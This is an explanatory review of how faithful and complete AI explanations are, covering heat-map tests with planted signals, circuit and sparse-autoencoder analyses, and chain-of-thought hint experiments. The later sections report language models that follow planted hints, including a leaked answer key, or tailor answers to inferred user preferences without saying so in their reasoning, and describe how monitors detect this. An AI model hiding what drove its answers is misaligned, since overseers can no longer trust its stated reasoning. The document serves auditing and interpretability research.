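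With real data, nobody knows in advance what a classifier uses, so researchers have added artificial signals to images and checked whether explanation methods find them, much as others plant rules in language models. It is hard to make sure that the classifier uses the planted signal, because it may ignore a watermark that predicts the label perfectly if the rest of the image is also enough to predict it.

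Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by randomly switching some of the original labels. For a pair of similar bird species, they kept each label with probability *r* and otherwise changed it to the other species. A classifier that uses only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5, the birds don't help predict the label. Zhou and colleagues then altered the images that had one of the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring an area. Any classifier that scores well must be using the alteration or its absence.

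They trained 100 classifiers this way, and 70% reached more than 95% accuracy. A correct heat map should have put almost all the importance in the altered area, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP, which divides credit among features using a rule from game theory, did best, with 69% of the importance in areas that covered 40% of the image. A heat map of random numbers would have put 40% there, so even the best result was closer to random than it first appears.

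The experiment showed that heat maps give too little credit to a signal the classifier uses. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined whether heat maps can distinguish that signal from one that carries no information. They used 4,800 pictures of cats and as many of dogs, and trained classifiers on three versions:

- **Informative:** 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark.
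- **Uninformative:** half of each had the watermark.
- **Absent:** no picture had it.

Classifiers from the first group did use the watermark, since their AUC dropped from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Yet the heat maps looked much the same for all three groups. Pixels in the watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

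Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly respond to conspicuous parts of the picture. A simple edge-detection filter, which has no access to the classifier, gave similar results. They also retrained the classifiers on pictures with the brightness coding reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, but two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

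Some of the importance that heat maps assign to an uninformative watermark may be correct. Classifiers that had never seen a watermark dropped from an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 on the first version of the data, so the watermark did disturb them. A good classifier may also need to detect a watermark to discount it, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. But neither point helps someone who wants to find shortcuts, because the heat maps barely differed between a classifier that used the watermark as evidence and one that did not.

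The heat maps in the X-ray audit are weak evidence that the classifiers relied on side markers. The markers are bright letters with sharp edges, so a heat map might highlight them whatever the network had learned. The main evidence against the classifiers comes from swapping the markers, and it would be just as strong without the maps.

### What human reviewers notice

Auditors often give people explanations and ask whether anything looks wrong. Adebayo and colleagues tested this approach in 2022 with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers were sound, and others relied on a planted signal. The researchers warned only some participants that such signals might be present. The table gives the median ratings.

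| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not reject the faulty models with any of the methods, although heat maps and concept scores seem to have raised some doubt, lowering the median from 4 to 3. With a warning, only those who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. That method can score a concept only if somebody supplies it, so these participants knew there might be a false signal and also had a tool that tested for that specific signal.

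Adebayo and colleagues' advice for heat maps follows the same logic. The reviewer needs images that contain the suspected signal and must request the explanation for the class associated with that signal. Even then, the heat maps revealed tags and stripes but worked poorly for a blurred background. Reviewers therefore need a list of suspected signals from someone who knows how the data were collected.

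Reviewers also have to decide whether a loose match between an explanation and an image matters. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people railway scenes that an AI had supposedly classified as dangerous or not. Müller made up the decisions and the explanations so that she could control them exactly. Each explanation consisted of five pictures of what the AI had supposedly detected in the scene. Participants rated the AI's work from 0 to 100. The examples in the table are for a scene with a person walking on the tracks.

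| Type of explanation | The five pictures show | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Participants noticed when the explanation left out the tracks, which make the scene dangerous. But they did not rate a harmless generalisation any higher than a consistent mistake about the action. Müller had expected them to value the generalisation as a sign that the AI had identified what mattered.

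Participants' opinion of the decision had an even larger effect. When the AI called a scene dangerous and participants agreed, a precise explanation scored 90.8 on average and an irrelevant one 44.3. When they disagreed, a precise explanation scored only 40.7, slightly lower than an irrelevant explanation of a decision they agreed with. This was not a mistake, because the instructions allowed participants to take the decision into account. But an auditor who wants a judgement of the explanation should ask for it separately from a judgement of the decision.

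Müller's participants could see everything they needed in the pictures. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied what people do when the information they want isn't there. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each participant saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time:

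- the contribution of each feature to the score,
- the smallest changes that would produce a better score,
- curves that showed how the score would change if one feature varied.

The researchers asked four questions about each explanation, and no explanation contained the answers to all four. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when the answer was missing, they rarely noticed and worked one out from their own assumptions. Seven of the nine participants took the features in the smallest set of changes to be the most important ones for the current score. All nine tried to read importance from the curves. One thought the applicant's record of paying on time was the main influence because its curve was the steepest, mistaking the curve's slope for the feature's share of the score.

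Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people can't read them correctly without knowing details that the explanations leave out. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct the mistakes, although the set contained the answer to every question. Participants tended to stay with the explanation they liked best and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation on request did not reliably help either.

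The researchers then built a chatbot that first told users why the current explanation could not answer their question, and then gave them one that could. In an online study with 316 people, this made participants better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support. The participants in both studies were not professional auditors, and nine interviews are too few to show how common each mistake is. But the remedy is easy to apply. If an explanation gives only the features that raised a score, designers can state on its label that it does not rank them or show what else the model used.

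### Whether accuracy and faithfulness are enough

Oh and Jin argue that a classifier's explanation does not necessarily reveal anything about the disease or the herons it classifies, however accurate the classifier and however faithful the explanation. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison checks whether the model reaches its answer the way the world produces the outcome.

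Their best example develops one of DeGrave's findings. Suppose that sick patients lie differently for an X-ray at every hospital where anyone can test the model. A model that relies on the lungs and one that relies on the patient's position will then make identical predictions on all the available data, so no accuracy test can separate them. Testing at another hospital exposes the fault only if the link between sickness and position is absent there; otherwise the tester learns nothing new. A sick patient who lies as healthy patients do would distinguish the two models, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Somebody therefore has to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward where everyone lies the same way.

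The paired test creates such cases, and it requires someone to know which edit changes the disease and which changes only the position. Oh and Jin say this outside knowledge is missing.

The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on the cue. A faithful explanation separates the two models in the example, since it points to the lungs for one and the position for the other, but it doesn't show which of these is a sign of disease. Any radiologist already knows that a side marker isn't, so the gap hardly matters there in practice. Finding out whether the brown spots are a sign of disease took a separate clinical study.

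Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, come close to testing this experimentally. They build networks that compute a score as a weighted sum of the pixels and use the weights as the explanation, so the explanation is part of the calculation. One version classified artificial images of simple shapes very accurately, but its weights were little better than chance at locating the shapes. Versions with a better-designed component for producing the weights located the shapes well. High accuracy and a guaranteed link to the prediction therefore did not ensure that the explanation identified the right evidence.

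This example is imperfect, because one could object that the weights were never a faithful account of the whole decision. Lobet and Chiaromonte think the network made its decision at an early stage and then produced weights that added up to it. If so, the weights are true only of the last step.

Oh and Jin go further and imagine a model that is right about every possible input but works differently inside from the phenomenon it predicts. The difference matters to a scientist who wants to learn how a disease works, but a hospital could still use the model. However, nobody can check every possible input, so an auditor always faces the situation in the X-ray example, where the model has been right on every input anyone has checked.

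One reply is to build knowledge of causes into the model from the start, so that it can use only proper evidence. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but point out that the knowledge still comes from outside the model and is just added earlier. Choosing training data carefully also takes outside knowledge. DeGrave's team improved its classifier by taking sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals, which they could do because they already knew that the hospital was not a sign of disease. Even then, the heat maps marked some areas outside the lungs as important.

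## Explanations of a model's internal workings

An explanation can name parts of a model instead of parts of its input. Researchers find these parts by experimenting inside the network, which makes the explanation seem more trustworthy than a heat map. But the named parts can do exactly what the researchers say while other parts perform much of the same function.

### Finding a circuit

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people. Researchers still use these tests. In one sentence, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, so the next word should be "Mary". The model's raw score for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its raw score for the other name, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

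GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output:

1. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names.
2. They ran the original sentence again, but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it had sent for the copy. If the score difference fell, the head had been passing on useful information about the names.
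3. They looked in the same way for heads that influenced the ones they had just found, and continued back towards the input.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues switched off all the other heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name belongs in a certain position, but not which name. The choice of replacement matters as much here as it does in masking part of a photograph. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a component whose output is the same for every sentence in the task. Setting that output to zero may ruin the score, while replacing it with the output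 from another sentence changes nothing.

Researchers can also run the reverse experiment, giving the model the altered sentence and restoring one component's original activity. As with removing and keeping parts of an input, each experiment misses something that the other reveals, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines them. It sorts the relationships within a circuit into OR, AND and additive types, the same three structures as in the invented bird classifiers.

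### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Here *F*(*M*) is the average score difference for the whole model, *F*(*C*) is the same average when only the circuit *C* is left on, and ∖ means "without".

- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| should be small for every subset *K* of the circuit, so that the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same components.
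- **Minimality:** for every component *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large, so that no component is superfluous.

"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than usual. It is a sufficiency gap measured on components instead of pixels or words, and it can miss redundant parts in the same way. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough, a researcher who finds only one will measure a faithfulness gap of 0. The completeness test detects the omission when *K* is the whole circuit the researcher found, because removing *K* leaves nothing of the explanation while the model still works using the other circuit.

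The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's score. Every component passed the minimality test, although some changed the score by only about 1% of its original value.

Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and then whole groups of heads with the same function, and found only small gaps. They also ran a search that built up *K* one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit failed the hardest test. The subsets from this search mixed heads from several groups and mostly had no obvious interpretation, so nobody could say what was missing from the circuit.

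One kind of omission occurs because some heads do little until others are switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. For comparison, they also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and without two heads that normally lower the right name's score. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's 0.46. Leaving out the backup heads hardly affects a test in which the name movers stay on. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

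The fuller circuit also leaves out all of GPT-2's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layers that are separate from the attention heads and process the information at each word's position. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all their tests of the circuit. In a separate check, switching off every MLP after the first made the model unable to do the task.

### The part that feature dictionaries leave out

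A single head or artificial neuron often does several unrelated jobs, so many researchers now work with smaller units. Sparse autoencoders and a related tool, transcoders, learn a dictionary of such units, called features. They describe the model's internal activity as

activity = sum of active features + remainder

The remainder is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and it has no interpretation.

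*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, presents a method for building explanations from such features. The method replaces a language model's MLPs with transcoders and produces attribution graphs, in which the nodes are features, input words and possible outputs, and the arrows show how much each node contributes to another. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a reader can see that they influenced the answer but can't trace what produced them.

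With the error nodes included, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only for one input, because the error terms are specific to that input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). A better test is to run the replacement without them. For a small research model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary then gave the same next word or word fragment as the original in about 50% of cases, excluding those the original got wrong and the easiest ones, where it was at least 80% confident. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and, even with 30 million features, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time.

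Reconstruction error doesn't show how much the remainder mattered to a particular answer. For this, Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also uses:

- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or words instead of error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.
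- The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the output from the input words by routes that pass only through features.

This completeness score is unrelated to the completeness test for circuits. The replacement score is stricter because errors accumulate along a route. If the output depends on a chain of four steps, and 20% of the input at each step comes from an error node, the completeness score is 80% but the replacement score is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

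People can't read a full graph, which may have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes and count them as unexplained. For a prompt about an acronym, the graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The published diagrams are simpler still, because the researchers group features by hand and leave out parts they consider boring. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for.

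Some omissions don't lower the scores. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model looked at one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it was attending to option B, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct, which is the interesting part. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although an answer may depend on a feature having been suppressed.

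A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team had tried. Even in those cases, the findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This rough estimate from March 2025 covers one model and one version of the method, so it is a poor guide to how often newer tools succeed.

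Work from 2026 addresses some of the gaps. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, now offers graphs for a small open model that include interpretable attention components developed by OpenMOSS. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* measured both scores on 300 conversations and found that they rose with conversation length. The reason is unclear, so an auditor should compare two methods' scores only on the same prompts.

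A more basic difficulty is that changing features also changes the remainder. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) describes experiments in which researchers changed some features and then supplied the exact values of all the later ones. They could reproduce the effect almost perfectly if they also supplied the remainder as it was after the change, but using the remainder from before the change left a mean error of 0.269. The exact feature values were therefore not enough to predict the effect, because part of it passed through the remainder.

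### Models with a known rule

For an ordinary language model, nobody knows everything an explanation should contain. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) avoided this problem by training 720 small models to follow rules that the researchers had chosen. Each model received ten fields describing a case, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answered yes or no. Its rule was a decision tree that used one to four of those fields.

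A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons for their decisions after each answer. Another third learned to give confident but false reasons, naming only fields that played no part in the rule. The rest learned only to answer, and when the researchers prompted them to continue with "because", they produced little of value.

To compare interpretability methods, Zhong and colleagues gave a stronger language model ten cases with the small model's answers, plus one method's output, and asked it to work out the rule. Another model then applied this rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how well the proposed rules identified the right fields, measured by F1. The score is lower when fields are missing or wrong, and 100% is perfect.

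| Information added to the ten answers | Models with no trained reasons | Models with faithful reasons | Models with unfaithful reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6% | 60.1% | 64.2% |
| The model's stated reasons | 65.7% | 80.5% | 56.2% |
| Relevance patching | 78.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| Gradients | 73.6% | 71.4% | 73.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 63.2% | 58.2% | 64.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 60.2% | 57.0% | 65.6% |

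Faithful stated reasons helped more than any other source, but unfaithful ones were worse than no reasons. When the reasons were missing or false, only gradients, which are slopes of the score, and relevance patching, which refines the same idea, clearly helped. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing produce the richest descriptions of a model's internals, but they added almost nothing to the ten answers.

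Even relevance patching missed a lot when the rules were complicated. For rules with four fields and no trained reasons, its F1 was 56.7%, roughly what someone would get by naming four fields and getting two right. The resulting predictions were correct 60.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% without any tool. Always giving the more common answer could be correct in up to 60% of cases, so neither figure is much better.

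Zhong and colleagues also examined the methods' scores to find out why most of the methods failed. The logit lens, one of those that failed, translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether the field belonged to the rule explained only about 2% more. For relevance patching, the corresponding figures were 3% and 56%. The model may well have been representing the car's colour, as the logit lens indicated, but a model can represent a colour without using it. Methods that choose phrases by their resemblance to a photograph make the same mistake when they cite the water behind a heron, which can be visible without affecting the model's output.

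These results don't show that feature dictionaries are useless for audits. Zhong and colleagues used dictionaries from 2024, before the rules were planted, so features that carried the new rules may have ended up in the remainder. The direct analysis of scores also didn't include circuit tracing, which may have done badly because the stronger model couldn't make good use of its output. But the task was much easier than a real audit, since every relevant fact had a name and appeared in the input.

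### Standards for a complete account

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a strict standard for explaining a whole model. They represent the model as a graph of operations and distinguish two kinds of coverage:

- Structural coverage is full when every node in the graph belongs to some part whose function has a verified explanation.
- Compositional coverage is full when there is also a verified explanation of every way in which the parts combine.

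For example, one part of a medical model may calculate a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts still doesn't know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. (Both kinds of coverage concern the parts of a model, so neither measures the share of a particular decision that an explanation reports.)

Merry and colleagues meet their own standard for PREDICT, a formula for the risk of heart disease that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They needed 12 explanations for the predictors, four for groups of predictors and one for the whole. The standard quickly becomes hard to meet for larger models. In a formula that adds up 10,000 features, each term is easy to explain, but saying that they all add up is true without being helpful. A fully connected network with only 37 nodes has about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections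 to examine and no natural boundaries between parts. The GPT-2 circuit falls well short of full structural coverage, if only because the MLPs are unexplained.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, ask for much less. Their paper, from June, opens with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, until a third study found that both were partly right. They want researchers to agree on minimum standards, and offer a ten-item checklist for claims about minimal circuits as an example:

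1. The explanation claims that the circuit is minimal or sparse.
2. There is evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.
3. There is evidence that it is necessary.
4. The circuit is small.
5. The result holds on new or different data.
6. The examples are not cherry-picked.
7. Experiments on the components support the causal claims.
8. The researchers compared the result with null baselines, such as a random model.
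9. They repeated the work from several random starting points.
10. They explored ties, where removing either of two components would have seemed equally good.

A language model reads the written explanation and marks each item as met or not. In a demonstration, a short account of the circuit for Mary and John met the first eight items but not the last two.

None of the ten checklist items covers whether the circuit is complete, which is the test that the real circuit failed. Showing that every component in a circuit is necessary doesn't rule out missing ones that also matter. Elsewhere in the paper, Lan and colleagues warn about redundant pathways and recommend switching off several combinations of components. They also mention that a researcher later re-examined the GPT-2 circuit with a different test, causal scrubbing, and recovered only fractions of the original score difference. They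 present the checklist as a starting point, and completeness would be a sensible eleventh item. The tool checks the write-up of a circuit and doesn't run any tests on the model.

### When a partial account is enough

Merry and colleagues define an explanation as something for a particular audience and purpose, and by that definition an incomplete circuit may be adequate. The GPT-2 circuit, for example, relies on detecting repeated names, so Wang and colleagues guessed that the model would do worse if both names appeared twice. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but their explanation did lead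 them to it despite having large gaps.

Lan and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this view, that practical success is all the proof an explanation needs. They reply that someone still has to define success and check that the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.

The opposing worry is that the missing part may contain a pathway that rarely acts but matters greatly for safety when it does. Average coverage is almost useless for detecting such an omission. If a pathway completely controls the output for one prompt in 10,000 and does nothing for the others, an explanation that leaves it out loses at most 0.01 percentage points of average coverage. Merry and colleagues advise caution with statements such as "90% explained" for a similar reason, since it is hard to know in advance which part is the most important to explain.

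There is also some evidence that the tools work worst on the prompts a safety auditor would care about. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They note that the prompt was unlike the text they had trained the dictionary on. Many attacks are probably unlike that text too.

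Which view is right depends on the claim. Researchers can show that a mechanism exists, or repair a known fault, using only the part of the model they have tested, but to claim that the model has no other route to some behaviour, they also need to know about the part they left out. An auditor checking such a claim should start with the prompts that have the largest share of error nodes, not with the average. It also helps to switch off the known circuit and see what takes over, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers. Neither method will find a pathway that none of the test prompts activates.

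## Reasons that language models state for their answers

A language model can also explain its answer in ordinary words, which people can read without access to the model's internals. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought, and users can also ask for reasons afterwards. Even if every stated reason is true, the explanation may leave out the main influence on the answer, such as a remark in the question about what an expert believes.

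### The hint experiment

To detect this kind of omission, researchers plant an influence themselves, so that they know what the model should have mentioned. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the experiment in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again, with a hint that points to one of the wrong answers.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
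4. Check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought.

In April 2025, Anthropic published the best-known test of whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both.

In March 2026, Young reported testing 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests as possible reasons that his hints were blunter, that the model may have been updated, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement.

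The table shows five of the six hints. The sixth, which moved the hinted answer to the top of the list, rarely changed an answer. For the first column of figures, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other language models judged the responses that had none.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
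|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags in the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint moves from second-lowest to highest between the two methods, and Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh among the models to first, although Young writes that relative rankings are stable. A model can mention a professor without admitting that the professor's opinion determined its answer, so an auditor should ask whether a published rate counts mentions or admissions.

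Which text the auditor reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 switched answers from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its visible answer, and in another 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. An auditor who read only the visible answers would have missed the hint about two thirds of the time.

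### Newer models and less obvious cues

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in August, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models saw cues that revealed a user's preferences, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, before answering questions like how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cues appeared in the user's message or in a software tool's output. Some summarized the preferences plainly, while others required the model to infer them, for instance from emails or browsing history.

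Gema and colleagues checked whether models recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether they mentioned the cue. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer it. When the cue came through a tool and had to be inferred, about 25% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers at the lower of its two reasoning settings followed the preference with no recorded decision to do so.

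They also asked another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to pick out the tailored answers. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73 when it read both the answers and the reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised the AUC by at most 0.019 for cues in the user's message, and by no detectable amount for cues from a tool.

Models seem to omit a hint from their stated reasoning less often when using it requires computation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026) reports that all eleven models it tested sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, at rates that differed about tenfold between models. The models rarely followed complex hints without mentioning them, though Qwen3.5-122B was a clear exception. An auditor can therefore trust a chain of thought more if the model could hardly have used the suspected influence without writing out some steps.

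A model may switch its answer even when the hint had no effect, because models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. The risk of mistaking this variation for the hint's effect is greater when the hint is correct. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) kept problems that a model got wrong without a hint and right with one, but a second attempt without the hint might also have succeeded. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* subtracts a no-hint baseline to correct for this. It also found that models followed complex hints only about half as often once the test excluded questions they couldn't solve unaided. The simplest way to check a single case is to ask the question many times with the hint and many times without it.

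### What a missing mention shows

Suppose a model switches to the professor's answer and supports it with a page of chemistry that never mentions the professor. The omission clearly lowers the explanation's coverage, but whether it also makes the explanation unfaithful is disputed.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that if a hint changes a model's answer but the reasoning stays nearly the same, the hint's influence must have bypassed the reasoning, so the reasoning no longer represents the computation behind the answer.

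*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that a model's stated reasoning may be a true but compressed account. Its main experiments used three small models and three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares marking an option. The usual hint test classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful in every setting. The paper then tested these explanations in other ways.

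One test replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed for more than 20% of the explanations in many settings, and for 60% in one. Another test trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

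A third experiment sampled 128 responses to each hinted question. From those that gave the hinted answer, it estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. For the professor hint and *k* = 16, that chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. For the other hints, the chance hardly rose with *k*. The paper argues that the rise for professor hints points to incompleteness, because more responses wouldn't help if the model were truly unfaithful.

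This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure can't fall as *k* grows. A model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its responses would score 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, at *k* = 16. If it mentioned the metadata in 0.5% of them, it would score only 8%. Different rates of mention could therefore produce both the steep curve and the flat ones. Also, only 36% of the explanations that the judge flagged really mentioned the hint, and one false alarm among 16 responses is enough to count as a success. The paper reports that its two other tests gave the same findings on explanations with no hint-related words.

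The last experiment is more informative. It measures how the probability *p* of the hinted answer changes when the hint and the reasoning change separately:

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, old reasoning) − *p*(original question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(original question, new reasoning) − *p*(original question, old reasoning)

The new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, and it does not mention the hint. Suppose *p* is 0.10 for the original question with the old reasoning. If adding only the hint raises *p* to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If substituting only the new reasoning raises *p* to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35, and much of the hint's influence comes through the written reasoning.

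With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally the larger of the two for metadata, and the indirect effect was larger for black squares. So the reasoning often contributed to the answer. But the professor's opinion might push a model toward an answer, and the model might then write a poor argument for it and follow that argument. The reader would then be wrong about where the answer came from, even though the indirect effect would be large.

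### Telling the two readings apart

To check a particular answer, the auditor should test the reasons the model gave for it. Suppose a question about a patient's drug dose mentions that a professor favours a low dose. The model recommends the low dose and cites the patient's poor kidney function. Without the professor's opinion in the question, the model recommends the standard dose for the same patient. The kidney function was therefore not enough by itself to make the model recommend the low dose.

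The auditor now keeps the professor's opinion and changes the kidney function to normal. If the model goes back to the standard dose, the low dose depended on both the opinion and the kidney function, and the explanation was true but incomplete. If the model still recommends the low dose, the kidney function made no difference, and the explanation was unfaithful in citing it as the reason.

The auditor can also have the professor favour a high dose. If the model now recommends a high dose and cites the same kidney function in support, it is probably fitting its reasons to an answer it took from the professor. The auditor should run each version many times, and a doctor should confirm that the edited cases make medical sense.

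### Questions without a planted hint

An auditor usually has no planted hint to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. The correct answer is yes to one and no to the other, so a model that keeps answering "no" to both must be wrong about one of them.

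When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200. One of these responses included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, so a reader has to compare the two to see the inconsistency.

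Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The test detects only one kind of unmentioned influence, so Claude's low rate doesn't show that its stated reasoning was almost always complete.

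Rewording a question might also change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reason correctly from the wrong facts. This can't explain every case, because in 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the argument changed while the facts stayed consistent. Part of the bias also appeared in measurements of the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

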